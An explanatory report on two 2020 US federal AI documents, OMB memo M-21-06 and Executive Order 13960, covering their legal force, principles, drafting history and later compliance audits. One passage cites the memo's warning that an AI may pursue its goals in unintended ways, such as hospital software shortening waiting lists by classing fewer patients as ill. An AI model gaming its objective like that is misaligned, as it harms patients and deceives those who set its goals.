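# Donald Trump's first-term AI governance: the 2020 regulation memo and the trustworthy AI order

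## What are the two documents, and how do they bind agencies?

President Donald Trump's first administration issued two documents on artificial intelligence (AI) in late 2020. The first, memo M-21-06, dated November 17, came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues instructions to federal agencies and oversees their rules and spending. The memo concerns AI outside the federal government and generally favors regulatory restraint: agencies should make new rules only after showing that the rules are needed and that the benefits justify the costs. The second, the trustworthy AI order (Executive Order 13960), which Trump signed on December 3, concerns the government's own AI. It sets principles for civilian agencies that build, buy or use AI and requires them to list their uses publicly.

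Suppose a company sells software that reads chest X-rays. The memo applies to how the Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical devices, regulates the company. If the Department of Veterans Affairs uses the same software in its own hospitals, the trustworthy AI order covers that use.

The two documents also cover different agencies. The memo, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020), is addressed to the heads of all executive departments and agencies. It expressly includes the independent regulatory agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Congress set at some distance from the president. *Executive Order 13960* (Trump, 2020) excludes those agencies, along with the Department of Defense and agencies that work wholly in intelligence. The Securities and Exchange Commission therefore received advice on regulating AI in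 finance but had no duty under the order to list its own AI.

### Executive orders, OMB memoranda and OIRA review

An executive order is a written directive from the president to the executive branch. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that the Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them; the authority is accepted as an inherent part of the presidency. A valid order has the force of law until Congress, a court or a president undoes it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*. For example, George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed that order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in January 2009.

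An OMB memorandum ranks below an executive order. The director of OMB issues it on the president's behalf, and a later administration can withdraw it with another memorandum. It guides agencies in using powers that Congress has already given them. It cannot create a new power or excuse an agency from a statutory duty, and Vought limited the 2020 guidance to what the law permits. Most of the 2020 memo's instructions use "should". Fewer use the firmer "must", including those to avoid actions that needlessly hamper AI innovation and those on the contents of the agency AI plan, a report that each regulating agency had to send OMB. The trustworthy AI order has stricter wording, since agencies "shall adhere" to its principles, but phrases such as "as appropriate" and "to the extent practicable" soften several of them, and the whole order depends on available funds.

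Nobody outside the government can enforce either document. The trustworthy AI order ends with a standard clause saying it creates no rights enforceable by any party against the United States. The memo has no such clause, but it is addressed only to agency heads, and the 2019 order that called for it has one. Someone treated unfairly by a federal agency's software would have to sue under some other law, such as an anti-discrimination statute.

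Inside the government, regulatory review provides a more practical way to enforce the memo. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of OMB, reviews significant draft regulations under Executive Order 12866, which Clinton issued in 1993. A draft generally counts as significant if it is likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or to materially harm, for example, a sector of the economy, jobs or public health, according to the Environmental Protection Agency summary in Budget Counsel's *Executive Order 12866*. As the Center for Effective Government, a nonprofit group, describes the procedure, OIRA makes the final decision on whether a rule is significant. If it is, the agency sends OIRA the text, a statement of why the rule is needed and an assessment of its costs and benefits. For rules with the largest economic effects, the agency must also quantify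 costs and benefits as far as possible, analyze reasonable alternatives and explain why it prefers its own choice. OIRA then has 90 days to review the rule, with one possible extension of 30 days, and the agency cannot publish the rule during the review.

The cost-benefit test in the 1993 order calls on agencies to choose the approach with the greatest net benefits, meaning benefits minus costs, and not just any approach whose benefits exceed its costs. Suppose a strict rule would cost $200 million a year and prevent $300 million of harm, while a looser one would cost $50 million and prevent $200 million. Both rules have benefits above their costs, but the test favors the looser one because it yields a net $150 million, compared with $100 million for the strict one. Real cases are rarely this simple, because the order also counts equity and how gains and losses are distributed among groups,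 which are hard to express in dollars.

OIRA's review gave the memo much of its force. If an agency ignored the memo while drafting an AI rule, OIRA could raise the same guidance when it reviewed the draft. But the 1993 executive order affirms the primacy of agencies in regulatory decisions, so the legal power to issue a rule stays with the agency. In 2020, OIRA's review also did not cover the independent regulatory agencies, so the White House could do little more than persuade them to follow the memo.

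### From the AI leadership order to December 2020

The memo began as one item in the American AI Initiative, a federal strategy "guided by five principles" that Trump (2019) launched on February 11, 2019, in *Executive Order 13859*. Most of the order deals with research money, access to government data and computing power, worker training, and the protection of American technology from rival states. One of its ten sections covers regulation.

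That section, the sixth, gave the director of OMB 180 days to issue a memorandum to all agencies, in coordination with the White House offices for science and technology, domestic policy and economic policy. OMB was to use the memorandum to inform agencies' regulatory and other approaches to AI in a way that advanced innovation while upholding civil liberties, privacy and "American values", and to consider ways to reduce barriers to the use of AI. OMB had to publish a draft for comment first. Once the final version was out, agencies with regulatory powers had another 180 days to review their authority over AI and send OMB their plans.

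The memorandum was due on August 10, 2019, but OMB had not published even a draft by then. The same section had given the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement and standards laboratory, the same 180 days to plan federal work on technical standards for AI, and the institute's plan is dated August 9. That November, in Axios' *The unanswered questions in America's AI strategy*, William Carter of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, criticized American AI policy as a whole, complaining that officials kept saying the right things but were doing "not a hell of a lot".

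The White House released the draft on January 7, 2020. A formal notice, the Office of Management and Budget's *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020), followed six days later and set a March 13 deadline for comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020), the business lobby, sent its letter that day. The final memo appeared eight months later. FedScoop's *'Avoid a precautionary approach' when regulating AI applications, OMB tells agencies* (2020) noted that OMB had missed its 180-day deadline by about 15 months.

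By then Trump had lost the November 3 election to Joe Biden. Agency AI plans were due on May 17, 2021, almost four months into Biden's term. *New Guidance on AI Regulations as Federal Agencies Plan Transition* (2020), an analysis from the law firm Wiley, noted at the time that this timetable pushed agency planning into a new administration. The trustworthy AI order came later, 48 days before the inauguration, and OMB's roadmap of guidance under it was also due during Biden's term.

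The Congressional Research Service observes that outgoing presidents often use executive orders to lock in policy or secure a legacy. That might help explain the timing of the trustworthy AI order, but it explains the memo's timing less well, since Trump had demanded the memo in early 2019 and OMB had a full draft ten months before the election.

### Who made the policy

Russell Vought issued the draft memo as acting director of OMB and signed the final version as director. Michael Kratsios, the U.S. chief technology officer in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and his deputy, Lynne Parker, made most of the public case for it. The technology trade association CTA (2020) called them the architects of the American AI Initiative.

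Kratsios made three arguments. In an opinion article published with the draft, *AI That Reflects American Values*, Kratsios (2020) rejected the idea that the country had to choose between embracing AI and following its moral compass. The next day, at the CES technology show in Las Vegas, he said that heavy-handed treatment of AI would end up "stifling entire industries", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. He also argued on a press call that common principles would make regulators more consistent and help them issue regulations "at a good clip and speed", according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Principles Issued by White House*. This last argument is hard to reconcile with a reading of the memo as simple hostility to rules.

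Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Issues Guidance for AI Regulation and "Non-Regulation"* (2020) quotes Parker as saying that the White House had purposely avoided "top-down, one-size-fits-all, blanket regulations". The law firm also noted, however, that the draft took no position on any particular technology, such as facial recognition or deepfakes.

Trump said little about AI himself in these two years, and officials often supplied the reference to it. In the State of the Union address of February 5, 2019, he asked for investment in the "cutting edge industries of the future" without naming one. The Office of Science and Technology Policy tied the phrase to AI, quantum computing and 5G wireless in Twitter posts during the speech, MeriTalk reported. Six days later, the White House's *Accelerating America's Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) opened with a sentence under Trump's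 name about the "paramount importance" of American leadership in AI. That sentence comes almost word for word from the AI leadership order, so it is better evidence of what Trump signed than of what he separately thought.

Trump mentioned AI in two statements from early 2020. In *Remarks at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland*, delivered on January 21, two weeks after the draft memo came out, Trump (2020) listed AI with quantum computing and 5G as critical industries for which workers needed skills. He also boasted of removing eight old regulations for every new one, but did not connect this to AI. In *The Budget Message of the President*, sent to Congress in February, Trump (2020) called on the country to prioritize AI, 5G and "industries of the future". Neither statement deals with how agencies should regulate or use AI. The White House's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial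 Intelligence in Government*, the official summary of the December order, does not quote Trump.

Trump's most vivid reported opinions were about self-driving cars, and they ran against official policy. Axios' *Scoop* (2019) cited four people who had heard Trump say that such cars made no sense. In private Trump called the idea "crazy", and in 2017 told members of the Trump golf club in Bedminster, "I don't trust some computer to drive me around." The Department of Transportation was then removing barriers to the cars and issuing voluntary guidance instead of regulations, and Axios found no evidence that Trump had pressed these views on the people making policy. These are secondhand accounts of private talk, but they are a reason not to read the memo as a record of Trump's personal convictions. The second Trump administration has gone further in removing barriers. According to Axios' *Trump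 speeds rewrite of auto safety rules for the driverless era* (2026), it is rewriting federal safety rules to suit driverless cars and moving to allow robotaxis without brake pedals.

### What counted as AI

Both documents of 2020 take their definition of AI from section 238(g) of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, which became law in August 2018. The statute defines AI to include five things:

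1. a system that handles varied and unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that learns from experience and improves when it is given data;
2. a system, in software, hardware or another form, that solves tasks calling for human-like perception, thought, planning, learning, communication or physical action;
3. a system designed to think or act like a human, including cognitive architectures (computer models of how a mind is organized) and neural networks;
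4. a set of techniques, machine learning among them, designed to approximate a cognitive task;
5. a system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or a robot that pursues goals by perceiving, planning, reasoning and acting.

A system needs to fit only one of these descriptions, and the fourth alone covers a lot of ordinary software, including spam filters that learn from examples. The trustworthy AI order therefore treats the definition as a "reference point" for OMB to refine, and exempts AI inside common commercial products such as word processors. The AI leadership order defines AI as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", which makes sense in a document about research budgets but would be useless to a regulator.

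Vought also limited the memo's subject by focusing on "narrow" or "weak" AI, meaning systems that go beyond conventional computing to learn specialized tasks by extracting information from data. That described nearly everything on the market in 2020. The White House had listed diagnosing illness, growing food and managing money among the uses of AI, and the typical product for each was a system trained for one job. The draft memo, which had the same title (Vought 2020), expressly excluded "strong" or "general" AI, which might match people across many kinds of task or improve its own abilities, and called it "more theoretical". The final memo drops that exclusion without stating whether it covers more general systems. A present-day chatbot that drafts contracts, writes code and answers medical questions with a single model meets the statutory definition in several ways, but it is hard to describe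 as specialized.

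## How did the memo tell regulators to decide whether to regulate AI?

The memo contains no numbered procedure. Agencies had to piece the decision together from its opening pages, its ten principles and a technical appendix on rulemaking. In outline, Vought expected a regulator to do the following:

1. Identify a problem. It might be a market failure, such as buyers who cannot tell a good product from a bad one, but it could also be a threat to privacy, unlawful discrimination or confusion about existing rules.
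2. Check whether federal, state or local rules already deal with the problem, and whether private parties might. The agency should also look for old rules that block useful AI and consider repealing them.
3. Compare the AI with whatever it replaces, including the kinds of error each makes and the risk people already tolerate in similar systems. If nothing comparable exists, the agency should weigh the cost of going without the AI.
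4. Estimate the costs and benefits of each possible approach, in physical units such as accidents avoided as well as in dollars. The agency should describe in words whatever it cannot count, and consider fairness, dignity and privacy where they are relevant.
5. Consider alternatives to a rule, such as guidance or a pilot program.
6. Regulate only after deciding that federal regulation is necessary.

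Most of this was ordinary regulatory practice, and Vought acknowledged that many AI applications "do not necessarily raise novel issues". The main addition was that agencies should assess how a possible rule would affect AI innovation and growth. The steps did not have a strict order. The appendix had agencies consider alternatives to regulation from the start and encouraged them to consult the public before proposing a rule.

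### What the ten principles do

Three of the principles concern how agencies work. On public participation, agencies must give people ample opportunity to contribute at every stage of rulemaking, where feasible. On scientific integrity and information quality, they must rely on sound evidence and be open about an AI application's strengths, weaknesses and possible bias. On interagency coordination, OIRA must let every affected agency comment on significant draft rules about AI.

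The memo told agencies to consider risk, benefits and costs, and flexibility when deciding whether to regulate and how strictly. Vought expected them to look for unacceptable harm, or harm whose expected costs exceed the expected benefits, rather than try to remove every foreseeable risk. They should also consider which groups gain and lose. Flexibility means setting a level of performance and leaving the design to the company. A rule on driverless cars, for example, could set a maximum stopping distance without specifying which sensors to use. The memo called targeted schemes for checking that products meet such rules "essential".

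The other four principles, which are the most favorable to regulation, are public trust, fairness and non-discrimination, disclosure and transparency, and safety and security. Vought wrote that rules may be needed to protect reasonable expectations of privacy, and that a rule that reduces accidents can help an industry by increasing public trust. The memo told agencies to consider whether an AI application discriminates and whether it discriminates less than the process it replaces. Disclosure may include telling people when they are dealing with AI, but agencies were to check first whether existing law was enough. The civil liberties group ACLU (2025) led a coalition that cited the fairness and disclosure principles in a letter urging the second Trump administration to keep AI safeguards.

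The ten principles impose no duties on companies. A developer would have to disclose information or test for bias only if an agency issued a rule requiring it or a statute already did.

### Alternatives to a rule

If existing rules are sufficient, or a new rule would cost more than it is worth, the agency may do nothing or choose a non-regulatory approach. Vought gave four examples:

- Sector guidance, such as a policy statement or playbook, can explain how an agency sees AI in its field. Agencies should provide it where unclear rules are holding back innovation.
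- Pilots and waivers let a company try something that the rules would otherwise prevent. The agency can collect data from the trial and use it to decide whether a general rule is needed.
- Voluntary consensus standards are technical specifications that companies and other interested parties work out together. Agencies must prefer these to standards of their own, in line with an older OMB policy.
- Voluntary frameworks include datasets, tools and guides to managing risk, which agencies can develop or promote.

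The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, praised such methods in its *Comments regarding "Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications"* (2020) as "soft law" that can keep up with technology when formal rules cannot. It also acknowledged a legitimate concern that agencies could use soft law to extend their power without accountability. The memo does little to address this concern. Waivers should be consistent with its principles, but agencies need only "consider" telling the public what they learn from pilots, and only if the information is of significant public interest.

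### State laws

Vought also wrote that agencies may sometimes use their authority against "inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative State laws" that prevent a national market. Displacing state law with federal law is called preemption. The memo itself preempts no state laws, because an agency would need the power from Congress. Although the memo favors restraint, this passage gives agencies a reason to regulate, since a federal rule is the usual way to displace a state one. But Vought added that agencies should consider forgoing regulation where a uniform national standard is not essential, which would leave the states free to act.

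When the draft memo came out, an administration official called state and local measures examples of overregulation, according to VentureBeat's *White House urges federal agencies and European allies to avoid overregulation*. The official complained that under a blanket ban on facial recognition, civil servants might break the law by unlocking their government phones. San Francisco had passed such a ban in May 2019.

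The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported preemption, except perhaps in industries that states already regulate thoroughly, and asked OMB to define "essential", which the final memo does not do. American Action Forum was more cautious, arguing that states can test different policies and that some state laws have little effect outside their own borders. Trump's second administration later pursued preemption much more forcefully.

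### How strong is the restraint?

The phrase "regulatory restraint" comes from commentators and appears in neither version of the memo. Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) attributed a "philosophy of regulatory restraint" to the draft, and American Action Forum wrote of "restraint from regulatory action". The White House preferred to talk about limiting "overreach", as Reuters' *White House Proposes Regulatory Principles to Govern AI Use* (2020) reported, and Kratsios's stated goals included a "light-touch" approach. Restraint is a fair label if it isn't taken to mean a ban on rules. Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out that the draft had no such ban, and that the Commerce Department was then restricting exports of AI software for analyzing satellite images.

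The memo's firmest wording is about precaution, which in regulation generally means restricting a technology until its makers show that it is safe. Agencies "must avoid a precautionary approach" that holds AI to an "impossibly high standard" and so denies society its benefits. An OIRA official who thought a draft rule too cautious could quote this sentence against it, although read literally it rules out only impossible standards, and few regulators would describe their own standards that way.

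The memo uses milder language about holding back: "forbearing from new regulation may be appropriate in some cases". This permits restraint but hardly expresses a preference for it. The next sentence matters more, because it tells agencies to consider new regulation only after they have decided that it is necessary, so anyone who wants a rule has to make the case for it.

In a third passage, Vought wrote that agencies should compare the risk from an AI application with the risk that would exist without it. If the AI lowers the risk, "any relevant regulations presumably should permit that application". The word "presumably" leaves room for exceptions, but Vought did not explain what would justify one.

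By contrast, the appendix instructs agencies to match regulation to risk. For lower-risk AI, agencies can rely on disclosure, consumer education or no regulation at all. For higher-risk AI, they should consider the effect on individuals, whether back-up systems exist, and how to detect and repair failures. The memo does not define the tiers or place any product in them, so two agencies could reasonably disagree about which tier hiring software belongs in. For this reason, the Chamber had suggested that OMB eventually provide guidelines defining risk.

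### An invented example: hospital triage

Suppose a company offers hospitals an AI system that decides which patients need urgent care. In a hypothetical test on 1,000 urgent cases, the existing system misses 40 and the AI misses 30, but the improvement is uneven.

| Patients | Urgent cases | Existing system misses | AI misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 | 8 (4%) | 20 (10%) |
| Everyone else | 800 | 32 (4%) | 10 (1.25%) |
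| Total | 1,000 | 40 (4%) | 30 (3%) |

The presumption about risk favors allowing the AI, because it misses ten fewer urgent cases overall. But the chance of being missed rises from 4% to 10% for patients in Group A. Under the principle on benefits and costs, the regulator should also consider how these are distributed and whether the type of error changes. Under the fairness principle, it should compare the AI with the existing process, which missed both groups equally often. If Group A consists of, say, older patients or members of an ethnic minority, the AI might also violate an anti-discrimination statute.

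The memo has no formula for weighing 12 more missed cases in one group against 22 fewer in the other, but it does give the agency reason to consider options besides approval and refusal. The agency could approve the AI only for patients outside Group A. If hospitals used it for those patients and kept the existing system for Group A, they would miss 18 cases in total (10 plus 8), fewer than with either system alone. That assumes staff can tell in advance who belongs to Group A and can lawfully treat those patients differently, which would be doubtful if the group were defined by race. The agency could instead require the company to improve the AI's accuracy for Group A before selling it. Either condition would be a targeted rule of the kind the memo allows.

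### What changed between the draft and the final memo

Both versions of the memo focus on narrow AI. The January draft also excluded general AI, including AI that might show "sentience or consciousness", but Vought later dropped that exclusion.

Both versions of the memo also warn in Appendix A that an AI may pursue the goals people set for it in ways they did not intend. Narrow systems can have this problem too. For example, software told to shorten hospital waiting lists might class fewer patients as ill. Both versions add that existing approaches to risk remain relevant, because delegating decisions to people carries some of the same dangers. Only the final version acknowledges that the kind of AI, and how it makes decisions, may place new demands on those approaches. Neither version offers a way to test whether a system's goals have diverged from those people intended, although both list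 "capability control methods" among the things to consider for higher-risk AI.

Several other changes made the text more open to regulation. The final memo adds that "narrowly tailored and evidence-based regulations" addressing specific risks could help American companies compete. It limits the statement about refraining from regulation to "some cases", a qualification the draft lacked, and mentions that AI might violate anti-discrimination statutes. Agencies now "must", rather than "should", give the public ample opportunity to take part in rulemaking.

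Other edits favored business. OMB added the presumption that rules should permit AI that reduces risk, and a warning against mandates on companies "that would harm innovation". It also removed a reminder that the data used to train an AI system must be good enough for its intended use, although the Chamber had asked OMB to define that requirement rather than drop it.

The Chamber had also asked that agencies state a clear public policy need before regulating, that rules be technology-neutral, and that transparency serve both ordinary people and technical experts. All three ideas appear in the final memo. OMB also replaced the word "guaranteeing" in a passage on resilience after the Chamber objected that nobody can guarantee security. But other commenters had made some of the same points, so the Chamber may not deserve all the credit. CCIA (2020), a technology trade association, also wanted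 technology-neutral rules, and Google (2020) urged agencies to compare an AI application's risks with a "non-use scenario", much as the new presumption does. Despite the Chamber's strong concern, OMB kept a warning that AI could favor established companies over newcomers, and added that agencies working with industry must not help incumbents entrench themselves.

### The arguments over restraint

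Kratsios based his case partly on competition with other countries. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that "preemptive and burdensome regulation" harms competitiveness at a time when authoritarian governments are using AI to track and imprison their own people. This is a reason to weigh the costs of regulation, as the memo requires agencies to do. But it does not show that any particular safeguard would make America lose its lead, and the final memo acknowledges, in its line about narrowly tailored rules, that some might help.

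The second argument was about evidence. In a speech apparently given at the OECD in 2019, the text of which is on the online database LittleSis, Kratsios argued that governments should act on facts and not fear, and that the only way to gather the facts is "to allow innovation in the first place". This works best where failures are easy to see, such as a driverless car crashing during a trial. If hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant, neither the applicant nor the regulator may ever find out, so waiting for evidence could mean waiting indefinitely. The memo's pilots would help reveal such failures only if agencies used their option to collect data.

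The memo's instruction to match rules to risk fits the position Kratsios took in February 2020, when he criticized a European Union white paper for sorting AI into just two classes, high-risk and not high-risk. According to Nextgov's *White House Tech Chief Calls Europe's AI Principles Clumsy* (2020), he wanted a spectrum, and said that some AI would need "heavy regulatory scrutiny", which the United States was prepared to apply. Agustin Huerta of the software company Globant told Nextgov that the American approach seemed to focus too much on leading the industry and too little on protecting citizens from bias.

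Human rights and privacy groups made similar objections to the draft. Amnesty International's *Comment on Proposed Artificial Intelligence Regulations* (2020) asked agencies to put human rights first when deciding whether to regulate. It called for human rights impact assessments, regular audits, and a right to challenge automated decisions. The final memo tells agencies to consider effects on dignity, privacy and civil liberties where relevant, but only as part of weighing costs and benefits, and it includes no right to challenge decisions. EPIC (2020), a privacy group, wanted bans on secret profiling and on "unitary scoring", or giving people a single general-purpose score, but the memo bans no use of AI. EPIC also wanted the guidance to cover the government's own systems. OMB left these out, and the trustworthy AI order addressed them two weeks later.

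Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic (2020) and researchers from the university's Berkman Klein Center argued in a joint comment that regulation and innovation are "not mutually exclusive". The final memo takes the same position, at least on targeted rules, but its wording on this point is closest to the comment from American Action Forum, which accepted "narrowly tailored regulations" for "real and specific harms".

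Commentators disagreed from the draft onward about whether the memo would discourage useful rules. Knight (2020), in *White House Favors a Light Touch in Regulating AI*, warned that the principles might deter regulation just when many people thought it increasingly necessary, while Brookings' *New White House AI principles reach beyond economic and security considerations* credited them with going beyond the promotion of innovation. In December 2020, Alex Engler criticized the final version in Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*. He approved of its risk-based, sector-by-sector approach and thought the ten principles sensible, but objected that agencies had to work through them as a checklist before making any new rule, and that the memo covered innovation at length but harm only briefly. He argued that regulators already had rules to write, including ones on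 medical devices that change with new data and on algorithms in hiring.

Engler's reading goes further than the memo's text in one respect. As evidence, he quoted the sentence about regulating only when necessary "in light of the foregoing section", but that section is the one on innovation and growth, not the list of principles. The memo says agencies "should take into consideration" the principles, both for rules and for guidance and other non-regulatory measures. It does not prevent the Food and Drug Administration from writing a targeted rule for medical devices that learn. A later Brookings article, *How the Biden administration should tackle AI oversight*, repeated that the memo seemed meant to deter safeguards but allowed that this might be "an overly critical reading".

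Still, White House officials had described the principles much as Engler did. According to VentureBeat, Kratsios and Parker told reporters in January 2020 that an agency proposing any AI regulation would have to show that it followed the principles. The memo's template for agency AI plans is also one-sided. Agencies had to list the rules and policies that inhibit AI, and to explain how they had considered the memo's principles in any regulation they were planning. The template has no heading for harms that existing rules fail to prevent, and an agency that decided not to regulate an AI application did not have to explain why.

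## What did the trustworthy AI order require, and did agencies comply?

The trustworthy AI order set nine principles for civilian agencies and required them to list the AI they used, check it against the order, and fix or retire any that conflicted. Agencies were slow to produce the lists, and there is much less evidence that they carried out the other steps.

### The nine principles

Trump applied the principles, with some exemptions, to the AI that covered agencies design, develop, buy or use. Under them, an agency must:

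1. obey the Constitution and other law, including law on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties;
2. look for uses of AI whose benefits significantly outweigh the risks, and whose risks it can assess and manage;
3. keep each system to the kind of task its developers trained it for, and ensure that it is accurate, reliable and effective;
4. keep its AI safe and secure, including against people who try to manipulate it;
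5. ensure that experts, users and others, as appropriate, can understand how the AI works and what it produces;
6. define who is responsible for what, and document the AI well enough to trace its inputs and outputs;
7. test its AI regularly against the principles, and be able to override or switch off a system that goes wrong;
8. disclose relevant information about its AI to Congress and the public, within practical and legal limits;
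9. enforce safeguards, audit compliance with them, and train the staff who work on AI.

Suppose again that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses AI to read chest X-rays. The third principle would bar it from simply using the same software to read knee X-rays. The sixth would require it to settle who chooses the software, who checks its readings and who deals with its mistakes. The order leaves the amount of human review to the agency and does not require a doctor to confirm each reading.

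The seventh principle has a similar gap. Agencies "shall" ensure regular testing, but the order doesn't specify how often they must test or what counts as passing. It uses the weaker word "should" for keeping a way to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a failing system. If the X-ray software began missing tumors after the hospital bought new scanners, staff should have a way to stop using it, but the principle doesn't specify how bad the results must be before they do.

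Under the second principle, agencies are to seek out uses of AI whose benefits "significantly outweigh the risks", though it does not expressly forbid other uses. This threshold looks stricter than the memo's standard for private AI, where Vought had told regulators to look for harm whose expected costs exceed the expected benefits.

### What the order leaves out

The order excludes defense and intelligence agencies, as well as independent regulators such as the Federal Reserve Board. The Board now publishes an inventory of its AI uses under later rules cited in its *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026).

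The order also exempts some AI within the agencies it covers. Its principles do not apply to national security systems, and an agency can itself decide that a system is one. They also do not apply to AI inside common commercial products or to research and development, although they should inform research aimed at future government use. The order otherwise applies broadly, covering old and new systems, AI embedded in other software, and AI that contractors build for an agency. Agencies may leave classified and sensitive uses out of their public inventories.

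The exemption for commercial products made more sense in 2020 than it does now. More than three-quarters of the largest agencies reported in 2025 that they had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees, an OMB official said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) points out that, depending on the task, an agency's reliance on ChatGPT may matter a great deal even if ChatGPT counts as a common product. Some agencies now list their commercial AI separately.

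### The inventory procedure

An agency's AI use case inventory covers current and planned uses. While preparing it, the agency had to check the AI it already operated for conflicts with the order. For example, if the Department of Veterans Affairs found that nobody was testing its X-ray software, it would need a plan to either start testing the software or retire it. A designated official had to approve the plan within 120 days of the inventory's completion. The agency was to "strive" to carry it out within another 180 days, as far as its resources allowed.

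None of this could start until the Chief Information Officers Council, a body of federal technology heads, issued instructions. It did so in October 2021, about eight months late, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress.

| Step | Latest date under the order | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Council issues instructions | February 1, 2021 | October 2021 |
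| OMB posts a roadmap of AI policy | June 1, 2021 | October 2023, by GAO's reckoning |
| Agencies complete inventories | July 31, 2021 | New deadline of March 22, 2022 |
| Agencies publish inventories | November 28, 2021 | Many missing in November 2022 |
| Agencies approve plans to fix or retire AI | November 28, 2021 | 10 of 20 large agencies had full plans by September 2023 |

The instruction Lawrence and colleagues quote was to upload the inventory to an internal government website by March 22, 2022, though they treat that month as the new deadline for publication. The order allowed up to 120 days between completing an inventory and publishing it, which would put publication as late as July 20. They searched after both dates had passed.

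The roadmap took longest, arriving almost 29 months late. GAO eventually accepted President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023, as fulfilling the requirement because it set out the guidance OMB would write and the deadlines for it.

### The Stanford study of 2022

Lawrence, Cui and Ho, all at Stanford, carried out the first systematic check of compliance. They broke three documents (the trustworthy AI order, the AI leadership order and a 2020 statute on AI in government) into 45 requirements and searched for public evidence that officials had met each one. They counted late work as done and gave agencies the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. Even so, by late November 2022 they could confirm compliance with only about 27% of the requirements.

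The trustworthy AI order did worse than that average. Of its 16 requirements then due, the researchers could confirm two: the council's instructions and an AI track in a fellowship program that brings outside experts into government. They judged that two others had not been met, namely OMB's roadmap and the publication of inventories. They found too little evidence to judge the remaining 12. (One table in the paper swaps the columns for "implemented" and "not implemented"; the figures here follow its text and detailed tables.)

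The researchers looked for inventories at the web address the council had suggested, through a general search engine, on each agency's own website, and on AI.gov, the government's AI portal. They found no inventory for 168 of 220 agencies. When they grouped each department's parts together, 17 of 78 parent agencies had posted one.

The figure of 168 probably exaggerates the failure, because it includes agencies that may have had no AI to list. The Justice Department's inventory, for example, listed uses only at the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration, so the study counted the department's other 12 agencies as having no inventory. The council had not made clear whether an agency without AI needed to say so. A fairer test is the 49 agencies where an earlier study had found AI in 2019. Of these, 23 (47%) had no inventory.

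The published inventories had some odd omissions. The Department of Homeland Security left out the facial recognition system that Customs and Border Protection uses to identify travelers, even though the agency had a public website about it and had published six privacy assessments. The Energy Department listed 45 uses from three offices, although its fossil energy office alone had claimed more than 60 AI projects in 2020. Some of those projects may have been exempt research, but probably not all.

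The study acknowledges two important limits. It relied on public evidence, so it could have missed work that agencies did privately. The team also had to guess which agencies the rules covered. Several agencies, including the departments of Education and the Treasury, posted an inventory or an explanation after the team released its first findings in December 2022.

### The GAO audit and its follow-up

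GAO had more information than the Stanford team because it examined the inventories that agencies had sent to OMB and questioned officials. Of the 23 large civilian agencies it reviewed, 20 reported a total of 1,241 current and planned AI uses for fiscal year 2022. Of these uses, 888 were public, and only about 200 were clearly in operation. Two agencies reported having no AI, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was exempt.

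By September 2023, 18 of the 20 agencies in GAO's sample had published an inventory, a much better record than the Stanford team had found. But the sample leaves out small agencies, and GAO's audit ended almost a year after the Stanford team's review.

Fifteen of the 20 inventories had gaps or errors, and 13 lacked required details such as a contact person or whether the AI was in use yet. Nine agencies included a total of 277 research uses that they should have left out. The State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI.

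Only ten agencies had a full plan to make their AI comply with the order or retire it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and NASA had partial plans, and eight agencies had none. Two of the eight, Commerce and Interior, told GAO that they had already found their AI uses consistent with the order. GAO checked whether the plans existed but did not test any AI against the nine principles, so its audit cannot show whether the principles made any system safer or more accurate.

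Agencies had carried out four of GAO's 35 recommendations by July 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). One was the roadmap. Two concerned a list of job-rotation programs that could spread AI expertise, and advice on using them, which the government's personnel office published in February 2024. The fourth was a plan that the Transportation Department owed under the memo. Agencies had carried out none of the 15 recommendations on correcting inventories or the ten on plans to fix or retire AI. The tally may understate what agencies did because GAO requires proof. The EPA, for example, said that it had put its plan into effect, but GAO received no documents.

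### The newest inventories

OMB published the combined inventory for 2025 on April 14, 2026. Agencies originally had until December 2 to post their own lists, but the administration moved the deadline to January 28 because of a 43-day government shutdown.

GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the inventory at 3,611 uses. The Department of Health and Human Services has the most, with 447, followed by NASA with 425 and Veterans Affairs with 367. About half of the uses, or 1,818, were deployed or in pilot projects, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government more than* (2026), and FedScoop found that agencies had already retired roughly 9%.

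GovExec reports that federal AI uses have grown 105% since 2024, from 1,757. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69% growth, which implies about 2,130 uses in 2024. GovExec's lower starting figure is probably an earlier, incomplete count, so 69% seems the better estimate.

Even that overstates how much more AI the government is using. NASA reported 390 uses in GAO's audit, 18 in 2024 and 425 in 2025. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that the 2025 increase came from adding research uses, not from any major change in what NASA does. GAO had faulted NASA for including research in its first inventory, so the agency's total seems to depend on how it interprets the research exemption. Still, excluding NASA, the government's total rose by about 1,000 uses in 2025, and Brookings thinks some of the growth is real.

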